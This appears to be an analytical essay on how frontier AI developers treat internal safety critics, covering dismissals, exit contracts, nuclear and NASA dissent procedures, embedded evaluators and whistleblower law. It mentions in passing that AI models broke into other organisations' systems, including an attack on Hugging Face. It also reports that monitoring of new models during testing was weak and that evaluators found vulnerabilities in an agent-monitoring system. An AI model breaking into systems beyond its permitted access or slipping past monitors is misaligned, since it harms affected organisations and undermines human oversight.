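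On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. By writing that OpenAI had dismissed the three "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group", the lawmakers accepted part of the company's case, since the researchers deny sharing anything confidential.

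The same letter describes an earlier warning from two OpenAI employees, who told executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers cited the New York Times for this account and complained that OpenAI had left it out of its reply to a previous letter. By that account, the executives overruled the two employees, but nothing suggests that OpenAI punished them.

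The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, but their letter did not oblige the company to reply. By late November there appeared to be no published response, no lawsuit by the three, and no finding by a court, regulator or outside investigator about why OpenAI dismissed them.

One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, has not come true so far. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, although the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

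### Why companies cite confidentiality

AI developers have secrets to protect. Rivals could save months of work by learning how a model like Astra is built, and foreign governments are also interested. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom it charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. His arrest came after the three dismissals and cannot have prompted them, but it makes the company's caution easier to understand.

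It also drew attention back to Aschenbrenner. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), citing Reuters, mentioned his 2023 warning when describing years of staff complaints about weak internal security. One charge involving an alleged Saudi connection does not prove that his memo about China was right, and it is not evidence of why OpenAI fired him.

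An employer with a bad motive can also easily use a confidentiality breach to justify a dismissal. Confidentiality rules tend to be broad, almost everyone breaks one occasionally, and the company holds the evidence. To prove that a document was harmless, an accused researcher would have to show it to others, which would itself be a breach.

Safety staff are especially exposed to leak inquiries because their work often requires them to talk to outsiders. An evaluator must learn something about how a model reasons to judge whether its reasoning is readable, and the company may want to keep that information secret. In the Astra case, the detail that mattered most for safety was also a trade secret. Even an honest leak inquiry would start with the people who talk to outsiders, and because many of them are critics, it would look much like a campaign against critics.

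Suppose that 40 employees regularly talk to outside evaluators, and that half of them break some rule in the course of a year. They use an unapproved app, for instance, or send a draft without permission. A manager who wants to be rid of critics checks the phones of the ten most outspoken, finds five offenders and dismisses them. All five accusations are true, but 15 quieter colleagues did the same and kept their jobs because nobody looked. If the company had checked all 40 phones and dismissed all 20 offenders, the same five critics would have lost their jobs without any retaliation. (The figures are invented.)

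Proof that an employee broke a rule therefore does not rule out that the breach was a pretext. To judge that, an outsider would also need to know whose phones the company checked and why. Clear rules set in advance would help both sides. If OpenAI had named the permitted apps and required a recorded approval for each document, Balesni could produce his approvals or the company could show that he had none.

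The leak may be impossible to trace. According to UA.News, OpenAI employees with access to its source code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work separate. Still, if dozens of people could have known how Astra worked, having that knowledge and worrying about Astra are weak grounds for suspecting anyone of the leak.

### OpenAI's exit terms

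A company can also use contracts to silence critics. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Some of the agreements also forbade people to mention that the agreement existed.

That equity made up 85% of Daniel Kokotajlo's family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a blog post about the departures of spring 2024. He refused to sign and expected to lose the equity.

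Vox revealed the terms that May. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing it, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within days OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses or cancel their equity, which presumably also removed the threat to Kokotajlo's stake.

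OpenAI's threat to cancel vested equity could silence employees without being enforced, which weakens the company's defence that it never enforced it. An employee with $1 million of vested equity who saw only a 10% chance of losing it would still face an expected loss of $100,000 for criticising the company, and most people in that position would keep quiet.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed in full. They asked the companies to stop using restrictive contract clauses and to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with boards, regulators and outside experts. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee. A hotline may help someone who has seen fraud,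 but it offers less to a researcher whose managers already know and disagree with her opinion.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan pressed Altman further that summer, citing a "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions, and asking how the company protected whistleblowers. Altman had by then announced that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity, according to an article reposted by CapEdge.

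The withdrawal was quick for an employment dispute, and no court had ordered it. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that AI companies respond to exposure because they fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, making talent harder to keep and hire. The episode fits his argument well. Publicity had also helped McDonald at Thiokol.

Former employees, including Kokotajlo, remained bound by confidentiality agreements. A developer has a much better case for these agreements than for a ban on criticism, but the agreements limit what a critic can prove. Kokotajlo could say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he could not publish the internal documents that might have persuaded a sceptic.

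The old terms also distort the public record of how OpenAI treated its critics before May 2024. Some people who left quietly had nothing to complain about, but others may have had criticisms and kept quiet for financial reasons, so silence from former employees is not evidence that OpenAI treated its critics well or badly.

### The non-disparagement clause at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind used a non-disparagement clause in Britain that lasted for life. Google changed it in October and November 2026, but only in part.

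A lifetime ban on criticism is hard to justify as a way to protect secrets. A model's design may be worth hiding for the two or three years it usually takes rivals to catch up, but a separate confidentiality agreement can protect it for that long. A non-disparagement clause also covers opinions that reveal no secrets, such as the view that managers released a model too early. Google could reply that many employers use such clauses and that it does not want former staff attacking its products on behalf of a competitor, but that would be a reason for a ban of a year or two, not a lifetime ban.

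The clause against criticising the company matters particularly for a sidelined researcher who resigns, because outsiders will learn what happened only if she tells them. British law prevents an employer from using a contract to block a protected disclosure, but this may not protect her if her complaint is only that she lost her staff after arguing against a launch. If the company removed only some of the restrictions, she would need to check which criticisms the remaining terms still forbid, and she might well decide not to pay a lawyer just to give an interview.

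## How AI developers compare with other safety-critical employers

Some safety-critical employers have dissent channels, which are official routes for employees to record a disagreement and have someone other than their immediate manager consider and answer it. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an engineer who thinks the agency has made a dangerous decision can fill in a form, and a senior official has to answer her in writing. NASA and England's National Health Service also have dissent channels. AI developers mostly offer hotlines and policies. A researcher who leaves Google DeepMind may need a lawyer to find out which criticisms her contract still forbids.

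### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure

The NRC licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, and its procedure for "differing professional opinions" is for its own staff and contractors. They can use it once the agency has settled its position on a question. (A separate procedure, called non-concurrence, covers documents still in draft.) A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out these steps:

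1. The employee first talks to her supervisor or to the managers responsible for the decision.
2. If they cannot agree, she submits a form describing the agency's position, her own, and what could happen if the agency does not change its mind. A manager can submit it for her if she wants to keep her name confidential.
3. The official who runs the programme screens the form within ten business days and may try to settle the matter informally.
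4. A panel, normally of three people, reviews her objection. She can suggest members, the chair normally works in another office, and no member should have authority over her.
5. The panel agrees a written summary of her concerns with her and reports within 75 business days. It should not consider her qualifications or possible motives.
6. The director of the office that produced the disputed document decides within 30 business days and gives reasons in writing. The panel's recommendations do not bind the director.
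7. If she is an employee and not a contractor, she can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to its commissioners.

The rule about motives is useful, because people who see sidelining as hidden retaliation describe arguments that shift from the warning to the person who gave it. The choice of decision-maker is less reassuring, since the director usually runs the office whose work the employee is disputing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, complains in *NRC's Decision Making* that sympathetic members can never be a majority on the panel, because the employee gets only one nominee. But a panel chosen mostly by the employee would be no more impartial. In the 2017 case the group describes, the panel reported on 5 June, the director decided on 28 June, and the NRC published the objections, the report and the decision on 21 July.

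### What happened to people who used it

In a 2013 survey of Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees who had filed non-concurrences, 75% said they then received poor performance reviews. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought the agency had passed them over for promotion, and only 32% said managers had fully considered their views. The agency's inspector general confirmed several of the claims about poor reviews.

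Government Executive did not report how many people replied, but the number was probably small. The figures of 75%, 63% and 25% are consistent with a group of eight (six, five and two people), but 32% is not, so the agency may have put the questions about consequences to fewer people than the question about being heard. An NRC spokesman pointed out that the head of the risk analysis division had filed an objection that January and still had his job. This is weak evidence about what happens to junior staff, because the division head was a senior manager and had objected only a few months earlier.

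Everyone who replied to a 2016 survey of people who had used the NRC's differing professional opinion procedure felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement, according to Utility Dive, which did not report how many replied. Such experiences seem to have deterred most of their colleagues from using the procedure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of the NRC's workforce would have used it to raise a safety concern.

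The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* was more favourable about the procedure for objecting to drafts, calling it "a valuable tool" that the agency generally ran as intended. Both findings could be right, because an employee can receive a proper written answer through the procedure while her supervisor stops inviting her to meetings.

Outsiders know about these problems largely because the NRC is a public body; a private company could have studied them and kept the findings secret. Renee Pedersen, who had managed the NRC's dissent programmes for many years, wrote a 100-page study of reprisals, which the agency circulated internally in January 2018 (Lochbaum, 2018, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, requested the study under freedom of information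 law and appealed to the NRC against its redactions. Congress then passed a law requiring the agency to report on what it had done about the findings (NRC, *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*).

In March 2026 the NRC overhauled both procedures, which staff use about ten times a year or less in total. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the target time for a differing professional opinion fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Reviewers will set aside their other work until they finish, and a new screening tool will rank each objection by its importance to safety. "We don't want to spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important," said Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations.

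A fast answer helps a critic more than a slow one because the agency can still change course. But the two sides often disagree about how important the danger is. If the screener agrees with the managers that a one-in-two-hundred risk is tolerable, an engineer who disputes this may get a short review as a result. The NRC tried the new process on two draft documents and finished in an average of 7.5 days, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how it would handle harder cases.

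### NASA and the National Health Service

After the Columbia accident, NASA added to its management rules a formal dissent procedure, which Rocha's team had lacked in January 2003. An engineer who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. To dissent, she and the people she disagrees with write a joint memo that sets out the agreed facts, both positions and their reasons. The memo goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above that. Management records its decision and sends it to her, and she can appeal as far as the administrator who runs the agency.

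The best-known test of NASA's new attitude came in 2006, when its chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for a shuttle launch because of the risk from foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and publicly explained why. The shuttle returned safely, though that does not prove he was right. Both men kept their posts, but they were among the most senior people in the agency. NASA does not appear to publish how many dissents it receives or how many change a decision, and by 2011 Rocha was warning that managers invited disagreement less often than before.

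Since 2016, National Health Service hospital trusts in England have appointed Freedom to Speak Up guardians, whom staff can approach in confidence. A guardian passes the concern to someone who can deal with it, follows it up and reports patterns to the trust's board, but does not investigate or decide anything. The National Guardian's Office, set up to support the guardians, counted more than 32,000 cases in 2023–24. About a fifth involved patient safety, and in about 4% the worker reported suffering for speaking up.

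That 4% is far below the 75% of NRC objectors who reported poor reviews, but the two figures measure different things. Guardians record what they know while a case is open, and they work for the same trust as the managers, so they may never learn that a nurse's shifts got worse six months later.

| Channel | Who decides | Written answer | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinion | Usually the director of the office concerned, after a panel reports | Yes, with reasons | Several surveys of users |
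| NASA formal dissent | The next level of management, with appeals up to the administrator | Yes | None apparent |
| NHS guardian | The managers to whom the guardian takes the concern | Feedback, but no formal ruling | Annual counts of cases and reported detriment |

### What AI developers publish

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its terms for departing employees. Employees can report concerns to managers, legal or human-resources staff, or an anonymous hotline, and the company promises not to retaliate. Google makes a similar promise in its code of conduct and offers an ethics helpline.

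Anthropic's main procedure for reporting safety concerns is narrower. Under the 2024 version of its scaling policy, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards, staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer could go to the board. This would help a researcher who found that colleagues had skipped a required test, but not one who thought the required tests were too weak, because nobody would have broken the policy.

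A hotline or a breach procedure is not quite a dissent channel. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel for a hypothetical government-run AI project. The channel should resolve concerns as well as receive them, and a surrogate should represent the objector so that the objector can remain anonymous. The NRC's procedure has both features. As far as outsiders can tell, no leading AI developer has promised its researchers an independent panel, a reasoned reply and an appeal when they lose an argument about acceptable risk.

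Outside groups have rated the developers mainly on what they publish. In its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. It noted that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. That month the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders with concerns, began a campaign for the other companies to publish theirs, along with evidence of how well the policies work.

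*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The companies did particularly badly on independent oversight. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. But a company that matched the best scorer on every criterion would get 54% overall and 75% on governance, so the low scores are hard to blame on the novelty of AI.

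Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A company might treat its critics well without a written policy, or ignore an excellent one. Finding out how an organisation treats critics takes evidence that its policies don't contain, as an investigation at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shows. A scientist there had expressed differing scientific opinions, and the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) examined the evidence for two decisions about the scientist and how the agency had treated similar employees who were not whistleblowers. It upheld the complaint of retaliation over a performance rating but not the one over a reassignment.

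### Money, skills and secrets

Employees of frontier developers often hold a large part of their wealth in their employer's shares. In an invented example, a researcher with $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years would give up $1 million a year by leaving, on top of her salary. If the extra testing she wanted caused a three-month delay that took 2% off the company's value, each colleague with $4 million of shares would lose $80,000 and might find her case less persuasive. In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI at one that could exceed $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

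A public listing could eventually weaken this pressure, since employees who have sold their shares would have less money to lose by criticising the company. Employees in other industries have also had money at stake, including Citigroup bankers with bonuses and Boeing managers with stock.

Scarce skills should protect critics, because a company cannot easily replace somebody who understands its newest model. However, only a handful of companies train frontier models. A researcher who objects to one company's lax testing can move to a stricter rival, but one who thinks they are all going too fast can only leave the industry. Nonprofits offer some alternatives, such as METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

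Secrecy makes it harder for a critic to get a second opinion from outside, and the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI have probably made people more cautious about seeking one. But secrecy is a poor reason not to have an internal dissent channel. The NRC lets employees include classified information in their objections as long as they mark and handle it properly. An AI developer could do the same with details of a model's design.

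### Rules and regulators

A safety critic is harder to ignore when she can cite a rule. NASA's design rules for the shuttle forbade the tank from shedding foam, so managers had to explain each exception, even if their explanations were poor. AI researchers mostly have to rely on their employer's own safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development, and that every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. If a company has not set a limit, an engineer who estimates a one in two hundred chance of failure cannot show that the risk exceeds it.

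California law now gives these frameworks some force. Large developers must publish them and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The same law requires an internal reporting channel.

There is also no American regulator that has to approve a frontier model before a company trains or releases it. A nuclear operator, by contrast, needs a licence, and the NRC takes enforcement action against operators that punish workers for raising safety concerns. The NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns* explains that the agency wants workers at licensed plants to feel free to raise such concerns "regardless of the merits of the concern". Anthropic circulated a draft federal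 law under which the government would need a court order to halt training, and each order would expire after 45 days, according to Wiblin.

A powerful overseer doesn't by itself guarantee that critics are protected. The NRC withdrew its fine against the Tennessee Valley Authority. Officials at the US Energy Department, which hires contractors to run its nuclear sites, told Congress's auditing office of cases in which the department did little or nothing about the intimidation of contractors' employees (GAO, 2016). One contractor had allegedly dismissed a woman for cooperating with GAO.

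### The pacing letter and Coxon's resignation

AI developers also tolerate some open dissent that would be surprising at an airline. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for ways to slow AI development deliberately. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. By September, according to Nolan, it had more than 1,300 signatures, including those of senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

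The letter is good evidence that many employees feel able to criticise the industry's speed under their own names, but weaker evidence that they could criticise their employer's next launch. It asked the whole industry to act, so a company could agree without having to delay anything unilaterally. Punishing the signatories would also have been difficult, because there were more than a thousand of them, researchers like them were scarce, and many worked for competitors.

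Jacob Coxon went further that September when he resigned from Anthropic. After three years in research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Two serving Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, backed parts of his account. Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Neither Nolan nor Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, mentions any reprisal against Coxon before he left.

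Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani, and within days the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed pacing the most advanced research. This is some evidence that leaving can achieve more than writing another memo, but it is uncertain how much Coxon influenced them. Both companies had already endorsed the July letter and paused some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Hindustan Times reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed Coxon days before he resigned, and it presumably alarmed the chief executives too. Nolan writes that OpenAI had also begun training a model much more powerful than Astra about ten days before Coxon's announcement.

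Public resignations can also lose their effect as they become more common. Nolan remarks that dramatic resignations are not uncommon in the AI industry, and a tenth such resignation is unlikely to reach 100 million people. Each one also removes someone who might have objected to the next launch from inside the company.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor whose access inside an AI developer is similar to an employee's. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

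The arrangement lets a critic go around her managers without having to leak anything or resign. A researcher whose director has rejected her warning could explain it to one of the six, who could check it with the company's own tools. If METR thought she was right, it could publish its assessment without Anthropic's approval.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may tell METR whatever they would tell a colleague who works on the risk of misaligned models, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is so far the only group with this level of access. Organisations at the lowest of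 Anthropic's three access levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

The exclusion of architecture is the most important limit for critics. The OpenAI researchers who wanted models to keep readable reasoning were worried about architecture, so a similar rule would have kept an evaluator from hearing the core of their argument. OpenAI's arrangements were more limited that October. According to METR's announcement, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

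The small number of researchers is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell, a security executive, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the scheme to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams of them. Bank examiners also have a regulator's backing, whereas METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot order it to delay a launch. Since the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic could presumably end it.

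METR is reasonably independent financially but less so in its access. It takes no payment for risk assessments, but it acknowledges that its work depends on companies for access and free use of their models. Embedding should at least improve on what came before. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026) that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

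No employee is publicly known to have taken a rejected warning to an embedded evaluator such as METR. If one did, her managers may well guess that she was the source, since only a few people will have recently made the same argument internally. The evaluators can publish the warning, but if her managers stopped inviting her to meetings, it is unclear whether the evaluators' remit to assess "safety practices" would let them ask why.

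### Which differences are established

The clearest difference is legal. A nuclear operator needs a licence and risks enforcement action if it punishes workers for raising safety concerns, whereas a frontier developer in the United States needs no licence to train or release a model. In late 2025, most developers' published frameworks were also vague about tolerable risk and weak on independent oversight.

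AI developers have not published figures on what happens to their internal critics, but AI may not be the reason. The NRC and the National Health Service are public bodies that outsiders can hold to account. Boeing and Citigroup would be fairer comparisons for OpenAI, and as far as is known, they have not published surveys of their dissenters either. Some of what looks like a failing of AI developers is probably the ordinary privacy of companies.

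Shares, secrecy and a small job market could all keep critics at AI developers quiet, but these effects are only plausible. More than 1,300 people signed the pacing letter, while only 15% of NRC staff said they would use a channel designed for them. Nobody knows whether AI developers sideline critics more often than other employers do. The NRC's figures look very poor partly because the agency asked its staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could find out within a few months whether their own figures are better by putting the same questions to everyone who had formally objected to a launch and to a group of similar employees who had not.

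## Whether the law covers sidelining

A sidelined engineer whose company has no dissent channel can still ask a court or a labour agency to decide whether her manager retaliated. In any country, four questions decide whether the law protects her:

1. Whom does the law cover? It may protect employees but not contractors, or only employees with certain duties.
2. What must the report be about? Many laws require a suspected breach of law, and most also limit who may receive the report.
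3. How bad must the treatment be?
4. Who must prove the reason for it?

An AI safety critic usually needs a good answer to all four questions. Losing a seat on the launch review may be serious enough to count, even with no change in title or pay, because courts have accepted similar treatment. Her claim is more likely to fail because the danger she reported broke no law than because the treatment was too slight.

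### How bad the treatment must be

The leading American ruling is *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006). Sheila White, the only woman in her department at a Memphis railway yard, complained that her supervisor had insulted her and said women should not work there. The railway suspended him for ten days. It also moved her from driving a forklift to ordinary track work, which was dirtier and more tiring but came under the same job description. After she complained to the federal discrimination agency, the railway suspended her without pay for 37 days, then decided she had done nothing wrong and paid her for the lost time.

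The Supreme Court held that both the change of duties and the suspension could be retaliation. It said that treatment counts if it might well deter a reasonable worker from complaining, but that petty slights do not count. Not inviting a worker to lunch is normally trivial, but leaving her out of a weekly training lunch that helps her career might well be enough. Being left out of the launch review seems closer to missing the training lunch, at least if engineers who sit on the review tend to get promoted.

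White's case arose under discrimination law, but courts have since used the test under several whistleblower statutes. In *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), a federal appeals court applied it to ostracism. Anthony Menendez, an accountant at the oil-services company, had reported doubts about its accounts to the financial regulator and the board's audit committee. When the regulator opened an inquiry, Halliburton told his colleagues to keep their documents and named him as the source of the allegations. They began to avoid him. The court held that exposing him was itself adverse action, because anyone could have foreseen how his colleagues would react.

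The ruling gives an internal critic limited help. Halliburton was liable for revealing who had complained, not for every instance of shunning that followed. Everybody on the launch review already knows who objected, so the critic's manager has no identity to reveal. If her colleagues shun her without his encouragement, the case gives her little to rely on.

Some American tribunals take a narrower view. The licensing board in the Tennessee Valley Authority case read the nuclear whistleblower statute as covering only changes to pay or to the terms, conditions or privileges of a job. California's courts take a middle position. Since *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal* (2005) they have required a material effect on the terms of employment, which can include treatment reasonably likely to harm a worker's performance or chances of advancement.

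British law forbids subjecting a worker to any "detriment" on the ground that she made a protected disclosure. The usual test is whether a reasonable worker would or might think the treatment had put her at a disadvantage. It comes from *Shamoon* (2003), a sex-discrimination case brought by a chief inspector in the Northern Irish police whose superiors had stopped her from carrying out staff appraisals, though she kept her rank and pay. The House of Lords thought that losing part of her normal work could be a detriment, but she lost the case because she had not shown that the reason was her sex. The ruling is a close precedent for an engineer who loses duties, but not rank or pay, after raising safety concerns.

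The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is the most explicit law on sidelining. Article 19 lists 15 forms of retaliation that member states must forbid, including "transfer of duties", a negative performance assessment, withholding of training, and "ostracism". The list is not exhaustive, so withholding an invitation could count as retaliation even if a court did not consider it ostracism.

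### Who must prove the reason

The burden of proof matters a great deal to a sidelined critic because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Many American whistleblower laws use the contributing-factor test, under which the worker must show that her report probably played some part in how she was treated. The employer then has to show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

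Suppose a judge thinks it 55% likely that the engineer's objection played some part in her removal, and 60% likely that she would have left the review anyway. Under an ordinary standard of proof the company would win, because its explanation is more likely than not. But 60% is well short of clear and convincing, so under the contributing-factor test she wins. (The percentages are invented, and judges do not put numbers on these standards.)

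In *Murray v. UBS* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously decided that a worker suing under this test need not prove retaliatory intent. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it was independent. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it, and the bank dismissed him soon afterwards. He won a jury verdict, but an appeals court threw it out because the jury did not have to find retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that an employer could be liable even if it moved a worker because it believed he would be happier in a job without regulatory reporting duties. The worker's report must still have contributed to the employer's decision. In 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again because the trial judge had told jurors that a factor which merely "tended to affect" the decision was enough.

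Murray's case matters for the three explanations of sidelining because it makes the absence of malice a poor defence. Suppose the manager sincerely says that he bore the engineer no grudge, but that her objections were slowing the meeting down. If the objections were protected, he has admitted that they contributed to her removal. A manager who dropped everybody whose work had ended, whether or not they had objected, is in a much stronger position. The contributing-factor test therefore leaves reasonable room for the view that sidelining is an impersonal by-product of reorganisation, since an employer can prove that a budget cut would have happened anyway. The test is harder on managers who think critics should stop objecting once they have lost the argument.

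British judges give managers more room to act against critics by separating what a worker said from how she said it. In *Kong v. Gulf International Bank* (2022), an auditor had criticised a legal agreement and questioned the competence of the bank's head of legal, who then refused to work with her. The Court of Appeal accepted that the bank had dismissed her for the personal criticism and not for the disclosure. The distinction is reasonable in principle, since being right doesn't entitle a worker to be abusive. But people often take criticism of their work personally, and an employer who wants to get rid of a critic can easily blame her tone.

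In a British detriment claim, the employer has to show why it acted, and the worker wins if her disclosure had more than a trivial influence. In a dismissal claim, the disclosure must be the main reason, which is harder to prove. In *Royal Mail v. Jhuti* (2019), a manager hid the real reason for a dismissal from the person who made the decision. Kay Jhuti had told her manager that she suspected colleagues of breaking the rules on customer discounts. He pressed her to retract the allegation and falsely made her performance look poor. A second manager, who believed she was performing poorly, dismissed her in good faith. The Supreme Court held that the disclosure was the real reason for the dismissal, because someone above Jhuti had invented the performance problem to hide it.

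The Jhuti ruling has two limits that matter for sidelining. First, it requires an invented reason. If an engineer's work has got worse because nobody sends her the test data, a file that records the decline is accurate, so a new director who relies on it is not relying on an invented reason. Second, in *William v. Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal declined to extend the rule from dismissal to detriment. A sidelined worker can instead bring a claim against the manager who acted out of hostility, but she has to identify that manager and show what they did to her.

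Under the EU Directive, a worker need only show that she made a qualifying report and then suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the report caused the detriment, unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds". Of all these rules, this one most helps a worker who has little evidence beyond suspicious timing.

### What the report must be about

None of this helps a worker whose report does not qualify for legal protection. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who expose a breach of the law, and launching is legal if no law limits the risk that the engineer's director accepted.

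California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, is of this kind, as is the EU Directive, which covers breaches of Union law in listed fields and acts that defeat the purpose of those rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which Menendez and Murray brought their claims, protects reports of fraud and breaches of financial regulations. If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, it will cover their employees too. A researcher who thought the company had misled shareholders about a model's safety might then have a claim, but one who thought the company had accepted too much risk without misleading them would not.

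British law is broader. A disclosure qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show that somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger need not involve a breach of the law. It is unclear how probable the danger must be to count as "likely". In a case about breaches of legal duty, a tribunal read the word as more probable than not, and a 0.5% chance of failure falls short of that. But the statute's test is danger rather than harm, and one can fairly say that a 0.5% chance of death already endangers the people exposed to it.

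New York protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that also appears in the federal law for government employees. In 2008 a federal appeals court explained what makes a danger substantial. The case concerned Teresa Chambers, whom the Interior Department had dismissed as chief of the US Park Police after she told a newspaper that she had too few officers. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. It added that a danger would not qualify if it could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable" conditions. Whether a one-in-200 chance counts as improbable presumably depends on how severe the harm would be.

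The engineer may have made a disclosure even though her director had already read the same test report. Under British law, telling someone what he already knows counts as a disclosure. In 2023 California's Supreme Court likewise ruled that the state's general whistleblower law protects workers who report a violation the recipient already knew about.

### California's rules for AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower section, printed in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), forbids retaliation against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk", or that the company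 has broken the act's transparency rules.

A worker can qualify for the statute's protection by telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. An internal critic can therefore qualify by telling her manager, without going to a regulator. The list leaves out journalists and outside evaluators such as METR. The statute would not obviously have protected the conversations with outside safety groups that preceded OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026. A complaint to a manager, or perhaps a board member, might have qualified if its content also met the statute's requirements.

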